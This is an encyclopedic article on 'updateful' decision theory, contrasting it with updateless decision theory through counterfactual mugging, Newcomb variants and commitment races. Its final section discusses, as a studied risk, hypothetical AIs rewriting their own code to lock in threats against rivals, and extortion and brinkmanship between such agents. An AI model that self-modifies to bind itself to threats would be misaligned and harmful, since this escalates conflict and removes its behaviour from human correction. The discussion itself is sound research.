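# "Updateful": agents that decide after updating on what they observe

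## What "updateful" means and where the word came from

An updateful agent first revises its beliefs based on what it observes, then picks the action that looks best given those beliefs. The word comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. People use it mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence, and occasionally in academic papers.

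The word "updateful" was needed only once there was an alternative to updating before deciding, which may seem the obvious thing to do, just as "acoustic guitar" was needed only once there were electric guitars. That alternative is updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of a proposal that the cryptographer Wei Dai posted on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent uses the beliefs it started with, without revising them, to work out which complete plan would be best. It then carries out the part of the plan that fits what it has just seen.

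An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before a given observation. *Updating* means revising the prior by Bayes' rule, which removes the possibilities that the observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. If you draw a card from a shuffled pack, the chance that it is the queen of hearts is 1/52. If you then glimpse that the card is red, you can rule out the 26 black cards, and the chance rises to 1/26. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes it as a map from observations to actions.

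Now write P(w) for the prior probability of a possible world w, P(w | o) for its probability after the agent observes o, and U for how good the result is. Leaving aside for a moment how acts connect to results, the two kinds of agent choose like this:

- Updateful: on observing o, take the action *a* with the highest Σ P(w | o) · U(w, *a*).
- Updateless: find the policy π with the highest Σ P(w) · U(w, π), and on observing o do whatever π prescribes for o.

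### Both kinds of agent respond to evidence

An updateless agent's actions can depend on what it observes, but the probabilities it uses to rank its options do not. The name "updateless" is easy to misread as meaning that the agent ignores what it sees, and even some people who work with the idea talk this way. One participant in the online debates defended the name by saying that the theory "really does not learn from evidence", which is a fair description of the probabilities but wrong about the agent's actions.

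Suppose a room has a red button, a blue button and a light that comes on red or blue with equal chance. Pressing the button that matches the light earns $10, and pressing the other earns nothing. An updateful agent sees red, rules out blue, compares $10 with nothing and presses red. An updateless agent uses its prior to compare four policies. "Match the light" is worth $10, "always red" and "always blue" are worth $5 each, and "press the opposite colour" is worth nothing. It chooses to match, so it presses red when it sees red. The two agents behave identically here, and either kind can let its behaviour depend on the light. They differ in the beliefs they use to rank their options, since the updateful agent uses its beliefs after seeing the light and the updateless agent uses its prior.

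Dai made the same point with an urn in the original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn. A Bayesian would start at 1/2, go to 4/9 after one red ball and to 3/8 after two. Dai's agent never updates, but looks for the rule for turning past draws into predictions that scores best on average over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives the same 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8.

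It is easy to see why the answers agree. In the urn and in the room with the buttons, the prior value of a policy splits into separate pieces, one for each observation:

value of π = Σ P(o) · (expected payoff given o, if the agent does what π prescribes for o)

Each piece depends only on what the policy prescribes for that one observation, so an agent can find the best policy by finding the best action for each observation separately. Multiplying by P(o) scales a piece without changing which action is best. An updateful agent finds the best action given o once it has seen o.

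The split fails when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, asks the agent for $100 after a coin lands tails. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The two agents choose differently in such problems. One argument Soares and Fallenstein give for choosing policies is that an agent that does so can always behave like one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse isn't always possible.

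Ranking policies instead of actions is not enough to make an agent updateless. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose a rule rather than a single act and stop conditioning on its observation. In the room with the lights, an agent that has seen red and ruled out every world with a blue light no longer cares what its policy prescribes for blue. Even if it ranks whole policies, it judges them only by what they prescribe for red. The paper therefore prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

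### Two separate axes

The usual examples of updateful theories are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Agents using either theory update on what they observe before deciding, but they evaluate acts differently. A CDT agent weighs what an act causes, while an EDT agent weighs what the act is evidence for.

An EDT agent and a CDT agent choose differently in Newcomb's problem. Omega shows you a clear box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. You may take both, or only the closed one. Omega has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would leave the clear one, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that its predictions are right 99% of the time. Under EDT, taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it is full, so that choice is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice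 can't change what is already in the closed box, and taking both leaves you $1,000 richer either way. The two agents have seen the same things and drawn the same conclusions from them, so their disagreement doesn't come from how they update on observations.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has objected for this reason to presenting the theories as a progression from CDT through EDT to UDT. He suggests picturing a box with two independent axes, one running from causal to evidential and the other from updateful to updateless.

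*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) tests that independence with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works from the agent's genes. An updateless agent picks its policy in advance instead of deciding in front of the boxes. In the ordinary problem, going updateless would change a causal agent's answer, because a policy adopted before Omega makes its prediction can cause the prediction. In the genetic version, no policy adopted in adult life causes the agent's genes, so the causal agent still takes both boxes, while an evidential agent takes one box whether it chooses early or late. The causal agent may switch, however, if it chooses from a point before its birth and imagines being able to intervene on the genes themselves. "Updateless CDT" is therefore not fully specified without saying when the policy is chosen.

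Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, developed timeless decision theory (TDT) and summarised it in the August 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running. If Omega predicts you by running the same computation, your choice also settles Omega's prediction, so you should take one box. This link between choice and prediction is neither ordinary causation nor mere evidence. But a TDT agent still updates on what it sees before it asks which output would be best, so TDT is updateful, like CDT and EDT.

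UDT is updateless by definition, but its position on the other axis is less certain. LessWrong's wiki entry *updateless decision theory* says UDT treats consequences as EDT does, whereas Dai's 2009 post refers to the "logical consequences" of an output, which is closer to TDT. Christiano describes Yudkowsky's later view as both causal and updateless. That fits *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, which describes functional decision theory, TDT's successor, as updatelessness combined with an unusual notion of cause.

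| Theory | How an agent using it connects acts to results | Beliefs that rank the options |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | by what the act causes | updated (updateful) |
| EDT | by what the act is evidence for | updated (updateful) |
| TDT | by the output of the computation the agent is running | updated (updateful) |
| UDT | evidentially or logically, depending on the account | the prior (updateless) |

CDT and EDT appear here in their usual form. Either has an updateless version as well.

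### "An updateful TDT" and fair problems

TDT's place in that table explains why *Updateless decision theories* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a short entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, contrasts updateless theories with "an updateful TDT". Yudkowsky uses the adjective to specify the original TDT, before anyone combined its treatment of computations with Dai's refusal to update.

The contrast concerns which problems are fair. If Omega fines everyone who uses CDT, whatever they do, CDT agents will end up poorer, but that doesn't show that they choose badly. Decision theorists who compare theories by how well their users fare therefore need to say which problems count. For an updateful TDT, Yudkowsky counts the problems in which your payoff depends only on what you do given the sense inputs you actually got. Newcomb's problem qualifies because your payoff depends only on what you do in front of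 the boxes, and you really are in front of them. For an updateless theory, the class also includes problems in which your payoff depends on what you would do given any sense input, including ones you never receive.

That boundary matches the one in the algebra above. Inside the narrower class, the value of a policy splits observation by observation, so an agent loses nothing by updating first. Counterfactual mugging lies only in the wider class. A defender of updateful choice can therefore call it an unfair test, because it penalizes an agent for conduct in a situation that never happened. Defenders of UDT reply that your conduct on tails is still your conduct, and that Omega considers nothing else about you. The definition of fairness doesn't settle the dispute, because each side has drawn it to fit its own theory.

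### How the words arose

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on LessWrong on 19 March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai's post followed on 13 August. Dai begins by saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon, and offers an alternative pieced together from discussions on the site. The word "updateless" does not appear in the original text, which notes only that "Bayesian updating is not done explicitly". Instead, the agent has a list of programs it cares about, some of which call the agent's own decision procedure. When it receives an input, it compares the possible outputs by their effect on all those programs. A program that never gives the agent this input, and has no other link to its output, will run the same way whatever the agent answers. It therefore does not affect the comparison, and the agent does not have to set its probability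 to zero and rescale the others.

The name "updateless" appeared in the comments on Dai's post. Yudkowsky referred there to Dai's "updateless" decision theory, using the quotation marks himself, and called it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Dai replied that Nesov deserved the credit for the no-update solution to counterfactual mugging, and that he had only understood it and restated it more clearly. After Yudkowsky explained a little of TDT, Nesov followed what he called Eliezer's suggestion and distinguished TDT from "updateless decision theory", which he described as choosing a whole strategy. This suggests that Yudkowsky coined the name, though it doesn't quite prove it. Dai later added the name in a note at the end of the post.

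The theory changed after it was named. In Dai's August 2009 version, the agent looked for the best single output for the input it had received. In February 2010, Dai introduced a version called UDT1.1, in which the agent searches over whole policies, and most people now define updateless choice this way.

"Updateful" took longer to appear, though a similar word was in use from the start. In the thread under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a commenter discussing how far an agent's choices might depend on when it was programmed called some designs "timeful" and others "less timeful", a word formed from "timeless" in the same way. The earliest use of "updateful" found so far is in a comment under a 2014 post by Benja Fallenstein about agents whose choices affect whether they exist. The commenter asks about "something in between being fully updateless and fully updateful". This was almost certainly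 Dai, because the commenter claims *Where do selfish values come from?* as their own work, and the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists that post under 18 November 2011. Dai didn't explain the word, as if readers would know it or could work it out, so there may well be older examples.

Yudkowsky had used the phrase "updateful TDT" by 2016. By October 2020 the word had appeared in a paper, *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which has a section headed "Updateful Decision Theory". The paper defines the term much as this section does, saying that an agent using CDT or EDT, as conventionally formulated, updates on its observations in the situation at hand. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* argues against "naively updateful" theories, by which it also means CDT and EDT.

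Writers have also extended the word beyond theories and the agents that use them. They speak of an "updateful strategy", which an updateless agent might adopt if its prior favoured one, and of wanting an AI to be updateful *about* one particular question. One commenter called Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, "already updateful", because one can learn within it that a sentence is true. This use is a stretch, since axioms don't make decisions. The commenter worried that updating might be built into the logic any agent reasons with, before probabilities are involved.

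### Older names for the same line

Economists and philosophers had drawn much of this distinction well before 2009. Evaluating a plan *ex ante* means judging it by the prior, before the information comes in, and evaluating it *ex post* means judging it afterwards. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best ex ante. "Ex post" is a looser match for the updateful agent, because economists often reserve it for the point at which everything is known. An updateful agent decides at the stage they often call "interim", when it has seen its own evidence but the outcome is still open. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, treats deciding at this stage as a general feature of standard decision theory, which requires agents to privilege the perspective of the time of decision.

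Another pair of terms comes from work on choices spread over time. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees what it will want to do at each later stage, rules out any plan it would abandon, and picks the best remaining one. A *resolute* chooser, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended, adopts the plan that is best at the outset and sticks to it. Suppose a driver who can read your intentions perfectly will take you out of the desert only if you are going to pay $100 when you reach town. The sophisticated chooser knows that it would keep the money once in town, so it looks for a way to commit itself to paying, and stays in the desert if it can't find one. The resolute chooser plans to pay and sticks to that plan, so the driver takes it to town.

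Sophisticated choice is updateful choice with foresight. Resolute choice looks much like updateless choice, but a resolute agent keeps to a plan it actually made. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen under its prior, even if it never made a plan. This difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where you may first hear of the coin after it has landed.

The closest theory to UDT in philosophy is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) starts from cases in which agents who follow standard decision theory, and cannot bind themselves, reach disaster through a series of individually sensible choices. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued in 2004 that such cases don't count against a decision rule when the harm comes from the agent's inability to bind itself. Meacham rejects that defence. An agent following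 cohesive decision theory acts on the plan that was best by its initial beliefs, even if it never had the chance to commit to that plan. The draft is dated 20 May 2009, nearly three months before Dai's post. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, so it covers the whole updateless side of Christiano's box, but it does not include Dai's idea of the agent as a computation that a predictor might also be running.

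## How an updateful agent decides, and why it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging

The two rules given earlier left out how acts connect to results. Put that back, and let x stand for a possible outcome. An updateful EDT agent that has observed o takes the action *a* with the highest

Σ P(x | o, *a*) · U(x)

An updateless EDT agent looks for the policy π with the highest

Σ P(x | π) · U(x)

and then does whatever π prescribes for o. For the CDT versions, replace "given that I do *a*" with "if I were to bring about *a*", and likewise for π. Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends the updateful rule in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), words it carefully: the agent takes the best *available* action, judged by its prior updated on whatever it knows when it acts. The word "available" matters because a contract signed last week can take some actions off the menu.

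### Counterfactual mugging in numbers

The fair coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for $100. Being willing to pay would have earned you the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), rules out the easy reasons for paying. You hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't commit to paying beforehand, for example by signing a contract that fines you $1,000 if you refuse. You will never meet Omega again, so paying won't benefit you later. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic. Even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them, so you can't console yourself that a copy of you is collecting the $10,000 in another.

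| | Judged before the toss | Judged after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent goes by the left-hand column and pays. The updateful agent goes by the right-hand column and keeps its money.

Like a CDT agent, an EDT agent refuses to pay, even though it takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but that prediction earns the agent money only if the coin landed heads, and the agent has already set the probability of heads to zero. The possible winnings therefore add nothing to the expected value of paying. In Newcomb's problem, the agent hasn't seen inside the closed box, so its choice can still be evidence about what the box contains.

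Omega doesn't need to be a very good predictor for paying to have the higher value in the left-hand column. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, whether you would pay or refuse. A paying policy is worth 0.5 × p × $10,000 − $50, and a refusing policy is worth 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000, so paying is better if p is above 50.5%. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's agent pays if doing so makes the favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", which is one percentage point with these stakes. Omega's accuracy makes no difference to the updateful agent.

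The answer is more sensitive to which other beings the agent might meet. One commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%. An updateless agent has to count No-mega even after meeting Omega, whereas an updateful agent can then ignore it. Another commenter answered that a being with the opposite habits is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel. That seems right for the story as told, but it is a claim about the prior, and whether an updateless agent should pay depends on it.

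### Who gets the money

The updateful agent can agree that $4,950 was the correct expected value before the toss. It refuses to pay because it now knows that it lost the toss and won't receive the winnings included in that figure.

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Abram Demski, a decision theorist who works on AI safety, compares the mugging with a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor, enough to work out the prediction before choosing. An agent that uses this knowledge treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent in full, but it can foresee this choice, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that chooses as though it had never worked out the prediction takes only the closed box and gets the million.

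Demski calls such cases "all-upside" because the deciding agent itself gains, in the situation it is in. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside" because the gain goes to other possible selves that the deciding agent "does not even believe in any more", and the apparent size of that gain depends entirely on the prior. Demski notes that one can construct decision theories that get the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones. A defender of updateful agents can therefore admit that updating too eagerly is sometimes a plain mistake and still defend refusing to pay the $100.

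The distinction between the two types is not perfectly sharp. A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that computes "the box is empty" and takes one box anyway makes its own situation impossible, whereas an agent that pays in the mugging still exists and has $100 less. Demski accepted this and restated the contrast as one between swapping a possible world for a definitely better one, which is the all-upside choice, and taking a gamble, which is the mixed-upside choice.

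A symmetrical version of the mugging shows how much depends on who benefits. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead however the coin falls, and people who always refuse get nothing. This looks like a knock-down argument for paying, but it doesn't reach the original problem. Here the $10,000 is still on offer in the world you are in. An updateful EDT agent that expects to treat heads and tails alike can take its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on the other side, so it pays too. (One could weaken that evidence by asking for $200 on one side, so that the two choices are no longer alike.)

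DiGiovanni defends the refusal most directly. He argues that once the coin has landed, the world in which it landed otherwise "simply doesn't exist", and he sees no reason to keep deciding as though the outcome were still open. On this view, an agent that can commit to paying before the toss should do so, but one that is "born into" the problem after the coin has landed should not pay.

In a harder case for this position than the mugging, an agent that updates loses money however the coin lands. DiGiovanni takes the case from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. On Sunday, experimenters toss a fair coin and offer Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She then goes to sleep and wakes once if the coin landed heads, or twice if it landed tails, with no memory of the other waking. Each time she wakes, they offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails.

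The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so Beauty takes it. Suppose that when she wakes, she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads because it produces twice as many wakings, which is a popular but disputed way of updating. If she also follows EDT, she reasons that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so tails would bring her $12. The second bet then looks worth 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. She ends up losing $2 whichever way the coin lands, because heads wins her $17 on the first bet and loses her $19 on the second, while tails loses her $14 and wins her $12.

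DiGiovanni replies that what Beauty should do depends on the options she has. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that the two bets together lose money, and commits to taking only the first. If she can't, then when she wakes she has already taken the first bet, and she judges the second to be a good one. She loses $2 overall, but she never had the chance to choose or reject the two bets together. This reply is consistent, but it won't satisfy a reader who thinks that a certain loss must mean someone has made a mistake. The loss also depends on both of Beauty's assumptions. A CDT agent with the same beliefs counts $6 instead of $12 on tails, values the second bet at about −$2.33, and turns it down.

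### Would the agent rewrite itself?

Suppose that on Monday an updateful agent that can edit its own decision procedure learns that Omega will toss its coin on Tuesday. The agent doesn't yet know how the coin will land, so it uses the left-hand column of the table, where paying is worth $4,950, and rewrites itself into an agent that pays. One commenter under Demski's post concluded that studying theories like this is a waste of time, "because an AI won't keep them for long". The LessWrong wiki's entry on *updateless decision theory* similarly calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent, because agents using them refuse Omega after the toss but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

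Philosophers who study choice over time would dispute the wiki's wording, because they use "dynamic inconsistency" to mean making a plan and then failing to follow it. A sophisticated chooser never does that. If it can bind itself on Monday to pay, it does so, and pays on Tuesday. If it can't, it foresees that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay.

An updateful agent can consistently bind itself in advance to pay, yet refuse to pay when it is not bound. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes on his blog that everyone accepts the value of committing in advance if you can. He describes this as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan without making a decision of its own. We can therefore learn little from its behaviour about what a free agent should choose at that point.

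A theory is *self-recommending* if, when you use it to choose which decision theory to have, it counts itself among the acceptable answers. The sophisticated chooser's theory still seems to fail this test. Although the chooser never breaks a plan, on Monday it would swap its theory for one that pays. Meacham's dispute with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne over agents that can't bind themselves applies here too.

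Any theory can fail to recommend itself in some environment, however, so one such failure isn't enough to reject it. If Omega threatens everything you value unless you become a particular kind of agent, you should probably become that kind of agent. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski tentatively suggests a narrower test, which counts an agent as inconsistent if it regrets the decisions it will make after its beliefs change in foreseeable ways through its normal operation. Updating on a coin toss is part of an updateful agent's normal operation, so it fails this test as well. Demski has since worked on "tiling", the formal question of when agents keep their own properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of UDT.

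DiGiovanni accepts that an updateful agent should make itself updateless, but only with respect to the prior it holds when it makes the change, so the new agent is not quite a UDT agent. It pays if Omega tosses the coin tomorrow, but refuses if it already knew the result when it made the change, because that result is part of the prior it keeps using.

Dai questions this in the comments. Suppose you resolve today that, once you have settled the philosophy, you will become updateless with respect to today's prior. When that day comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, and that you didn't only because of a historical accident. Dai asks why you shouldn't then act as if you had made it at fifteen. DiGiovanni answers that a hypothetical predecessor, choosing between plans without knowing who it would turn out to be, might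 see a mistake, but "that's just not my perspective".

### A coin that landed before the agent existed

Benja Fallenstein found a case that separates the two reasons for paying. Omega says that it tossed its coin a million years ago, and that it would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has only ever seen a blue sky, so there has never been a time when someone didn't know the result and stood to gain by rewriting themselves.

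In 2010, Fallenstein concluded that if the reason for paying is that you would have wanted to become an agent that pays, it doesn't apply here, so you should keep your money. By 2014, Fallenstein had come to think you should pay even under a blue sky.

Part of the new argument uses the "l-zombie" (logical philosophical zombie), a mathematically possible conscious experience that no physical system ever has. If the coin had landed the other way, the people under the blue sky would all have been l-zombies. Omega could still have worked out what they would do and used that to decide whether to pay the real people under the green sky. So if l-zombies reason "I am conscious, therefore I exist, therefore I can ignore the other outcome", real people lose money. You are not an l-zombie, but you can't reason differently from your merely possible counterparts. In *SUDT*, which sets out a toy model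 of updateless choice, Fallenstein applies the idea to a related puzzle and argues that it works even if there are no l-zombies.

An updateful agent can accept every step of the l-zombie argument except the last. It does exist, the sky is blue, and the people who would have lost money don't exist. The argument therefore requires the same concession as the original mugging, and the 2010 point about incentives still holds. The ability to rewrite itself gives an agent a reason to commit to paying, but only for coins whose outcomes it doesn't yet know.

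Fallenstein's other reason for changing sides is a stronger argument against updating. You wake in the year 2100, and Omega hands you a button that will make you suffer terribly if you press it. Omega would have given you the button only if humanity had flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity had died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Suppose the two futures were equally likely to begin with, and Omega errs with a small probability ε. Given that you have the button, the probability that humanity flourished is 1 − ε if you press it and ε if you don't. An agent that updates in this way presses the button to "save" humanity, although the button has no effect on humanity's fate. Under the prior, the chance that humanity flourished is one half whatever you do, so pressing only adds suffering.

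That is a bad result for updateful EDT but not for updateful CDT, because a CDT agent considers what pressing the button would cause and doesn't press it. DiGiovanni concedes that EDT combined with this sort of updating can endorse what critics call "managing the anthropic news", and finds this counterintuitive, but regards it as the same kind of problem as older counterexamples to EDT that its defenders have come to accept.

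### Acts and policies

Perhaps the two theories don't conflict, because they are about different questions. On this view, "refuse" is the right answer to which act is best now, and "pay" is the right answer to which policy was best.

In *coherent care* (2026), Demski attributes this reconciliation to Daniel Herrmann and sees a similar view in Will MacAskill, who holds that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. The test case is Transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you can see into both boxes. Its versions don't all have the same answer. In the one used here, the small box always holds money, and Omega fills the large box if and only if it predicts that you would leave the small box *on seeing the large box full*. You see that the large box is full.

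With the amounts from the ordinary problem, $1,000 and $1 million, and a predictor that never errs, the four policies come out like this:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | leave the small box | large box full, $1,000,000 |
| leave the small box | take the small box | large box full, $1,000,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | large box empty, $0 |
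| take both | take the small box | large box empty, $1,000 |

An updateful agent that sees the full box takes both boxes, whether it follows CDT or EDT, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. However, such an agent will rarely see a full box. An updateless agent takes only the large box and gets $1,000,000.

Demski's discussion also describes the updateless agent as leaving the small box even when the large one is *empty*. A commenter objected that in this version an agent facing an empty large box should obviously take the small one, since Omega never asked about that case. The table supports the objection. If you would leave the small box on seeing the large one full, what you would do on seeing it empty makes no difference unless Omega errs and leaves it empty, in which case taking the small box gains you $1,000. If Omega instead checked only what you would do on seeing the large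 box empty, the best policy would be to leave the small box if the large one is empty and take both if it is full. You would then find it full and get $1,001,000.

Schwarz, who refereed a paper on functional decision theory and recommended major revisions, sides with the updateful agent here. His post *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) distinguishes two ways of measuring which agents do better. Among agents who face the same full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. If you also count how often each kind of agent faces a full box, those who take only one box do better. Schwarz grants that the wider measure makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he denies that it shows what you should do when you can see the money, and notes that even the engineer's answer depends on the environment, since someone might punish the agents that functional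 decision theory favours.

Demski thinks this division of labour fails, and gives two arguments. The first is that the reconcilers treat a decision problem as a *decision-point*, meaning a set of beliefs plus a list of available acts, which leaves out how an agent with a given decision procedure could end up in that situation. In the Smoking Lesion, for example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, so smokers get more cancer although smoking is harmless. CDT agents smoke. But a CDT agent that knows this about itself can't treat its own smoking as evidence of the gene, so the statistics in the story no longer describe it, and the decision-point alone doesn't reveal this mismatch.

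Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes in a decision procedure and returns a world. The function can call the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that Omega only imagines. If the agent's beliefs meet a suitable accuracy condition, you can run any procedure through Transparent Newcomb or counterfactual mugging and average the results, and the procedures that leave the small box and pay Omega get the highest averages.

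A reconciler can reply that averaging over everything a procedure might meet *is* the policy question, so Demski has chosen a measure that favours policies. Demski partly anticipates this by making the conclusion depend on agreeing to judge procedures by their average performance. Demski also admits that the method has a drawback, because a UDT agent needs a prior, which isn't given in the problem, while CDT and EDT agents need only the decision-point in front of them.

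The other argument is about what an agent is. Demski describes it as a collection of decisions held together by a shared purpose, much as an animal's teeth suit the food it eats. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set its parts against each other. But when the updateful agent saves $100 on tails, it costs itself $10,000 on heads, a trade it would have called terrible before the toss. If "best act" and "best policy" are separate subjects, nobody is responsible for noticing this conflict. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, but it won't persuade DiGiovanni, who thinks the self on heads doesn't exist and therefore has no interests to harm.

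The reconciliation also doesn't settle whether to hand over the $100, because a person who agrees that paying is the best policy and refusing is the best act still has to choose between them.

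## What happens to updateful agents in commitment races

Counterfactual mugging needs Omega and a coin. An updateful agent can lose in much the same way to an ordinary rival, as long as the rival can foresee how it will react. The usual example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0 each | −1 for you, +1 for them |
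| You go straight | +1 for you, −1 for them | −10 each |

Suppose an updateful agent sees the other driver throw their steering wheel out of the window. The agent now knows that the other car will go straight, so it swerves, because swerving gets −1 and crashing gets −10. CDT and EDT both recommend swerving, since the agent's choice neither affects the other car nor gives new evidence about where it is going. Anyone who can predict this reaction therefore gains by committing first.

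In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes "consequentialists" as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Kokotajlo uses the term narrowly, for agents that consider only the expected results of their options and don't care whether someone's malice created those options. An updateful agent that cares only about outcomes fits this description. In everyday life, concern for reputation restrains such agents, because giving in to a bully once invites more bullying. This restraint is weaker when the stakes are very high or the encounter happens only once.

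### Why the race starts early

Both drivers can reason this way. Suppose both are updateful and each knows this about the other. Let q be the chance that the other driver has already thrown out the wheel. If you throw out yours without looking, you crash with probability q and otherwise win, which is worth 1 − 11q on average. If you wait, the other driver commits first and you get −1, so committing without looking is better if q is below 2/11, or about 18%. The longer you wait, the higher q is likely to be, so committing looks best at the start, when you know least about the other driver. If you both commit at once, you crash.

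An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time, because a rival that works out what it has committed to is in the same position as one that sees the wheel go out of the window. Even thinking about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two standard formulas for a fair split, and they sometimes give different results. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Both would have gained if everyone had thought for longer, but each had a reason to commit sooner. Kokotajlo presents this as a danger to study and is not certain that it is a big problem.

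People can rarely bind themselves this firmly, but a program might do it by changing its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it helps agents that don't trust each other to cooperate, but also makes extortion and brinkmanship easier.

One commenter under Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. If you can't see whether the other driver has thrown out their steering wheel, their doing so won't make you swerve. An updateful agent may therefore have good reason to give something up to avoid information. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to act on your prior, and that two drivers who misjudge each other can still crash. A blindfold also doesn't stop a rival from predicting you by simulating you.

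Another commenter proposed commitments with exceptions, such as "I go straight unless I meet an agent of such-and-such a kind". Kokotajlo replied that choosing the exceptions takes thought. While thinking, you may discover a rival who will threaten you whatever you do, and if you are a coward, you will then make an exception for that rival.

### What an updateless agent weighs

An updateless agent that sees the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window follows the policy that is best according to its prior. Suppose a share p of the drivers it might meet are opportunists, who commit only if they predict that it will yield, and otherwise swerve. The rest are diehards, who commit whatever they predict.

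Always yielding earns −1 against everyone, because the opportunists foresee it and commit. Never yielding earns +1 against opportunists and −10 against diehards, for an average of

p − 10(1 − p)

This is better than −1 only if p is above 9/11, or about 82%. (The blind gamble had the same threshold, since it paid only if the chance of meeting a committed driver was below 18%.)

An updateless agent therefore doesn't always refuse to yield. If its prior puts p at 50%, never yielding is worth −4.5, so it yields just as an updateful agent would. But if two agents put p at 90% and 95%, both adopt a policy of never yielding. If they meet, they crash, because each bet that it was unlikely to meet an agent like the other. Seeing the other's commitment doesn't change what either agent does, since each has already decided how to respond to it, whereas an updateful agent in either car would have swerved.

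Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless early fixes its responses based on whatever it believed at the time. Demski describes two updateless agents facing each other as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

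### Ignorance and dependence

In February 2024, Martín Soto argued on LessWrong against the idea that superintelligent agents will avoid these problems simply by being updateless. He started from the fact that if your action depends on what a rival does, the rival has some control over it. In Chicken, always making the best reply to your rival's move guarantees that you never crash, but it also lets a rival who knows this choose your reply. Removing the dependence ends that control, but it also removes your protection if you have misjudged the rival.

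Soto argues that when you learn everything first and then decide which information to use, your rival can still exploit that decision if it depends on what you learned. If it doesn't, you have just chosen a policy from your prior.

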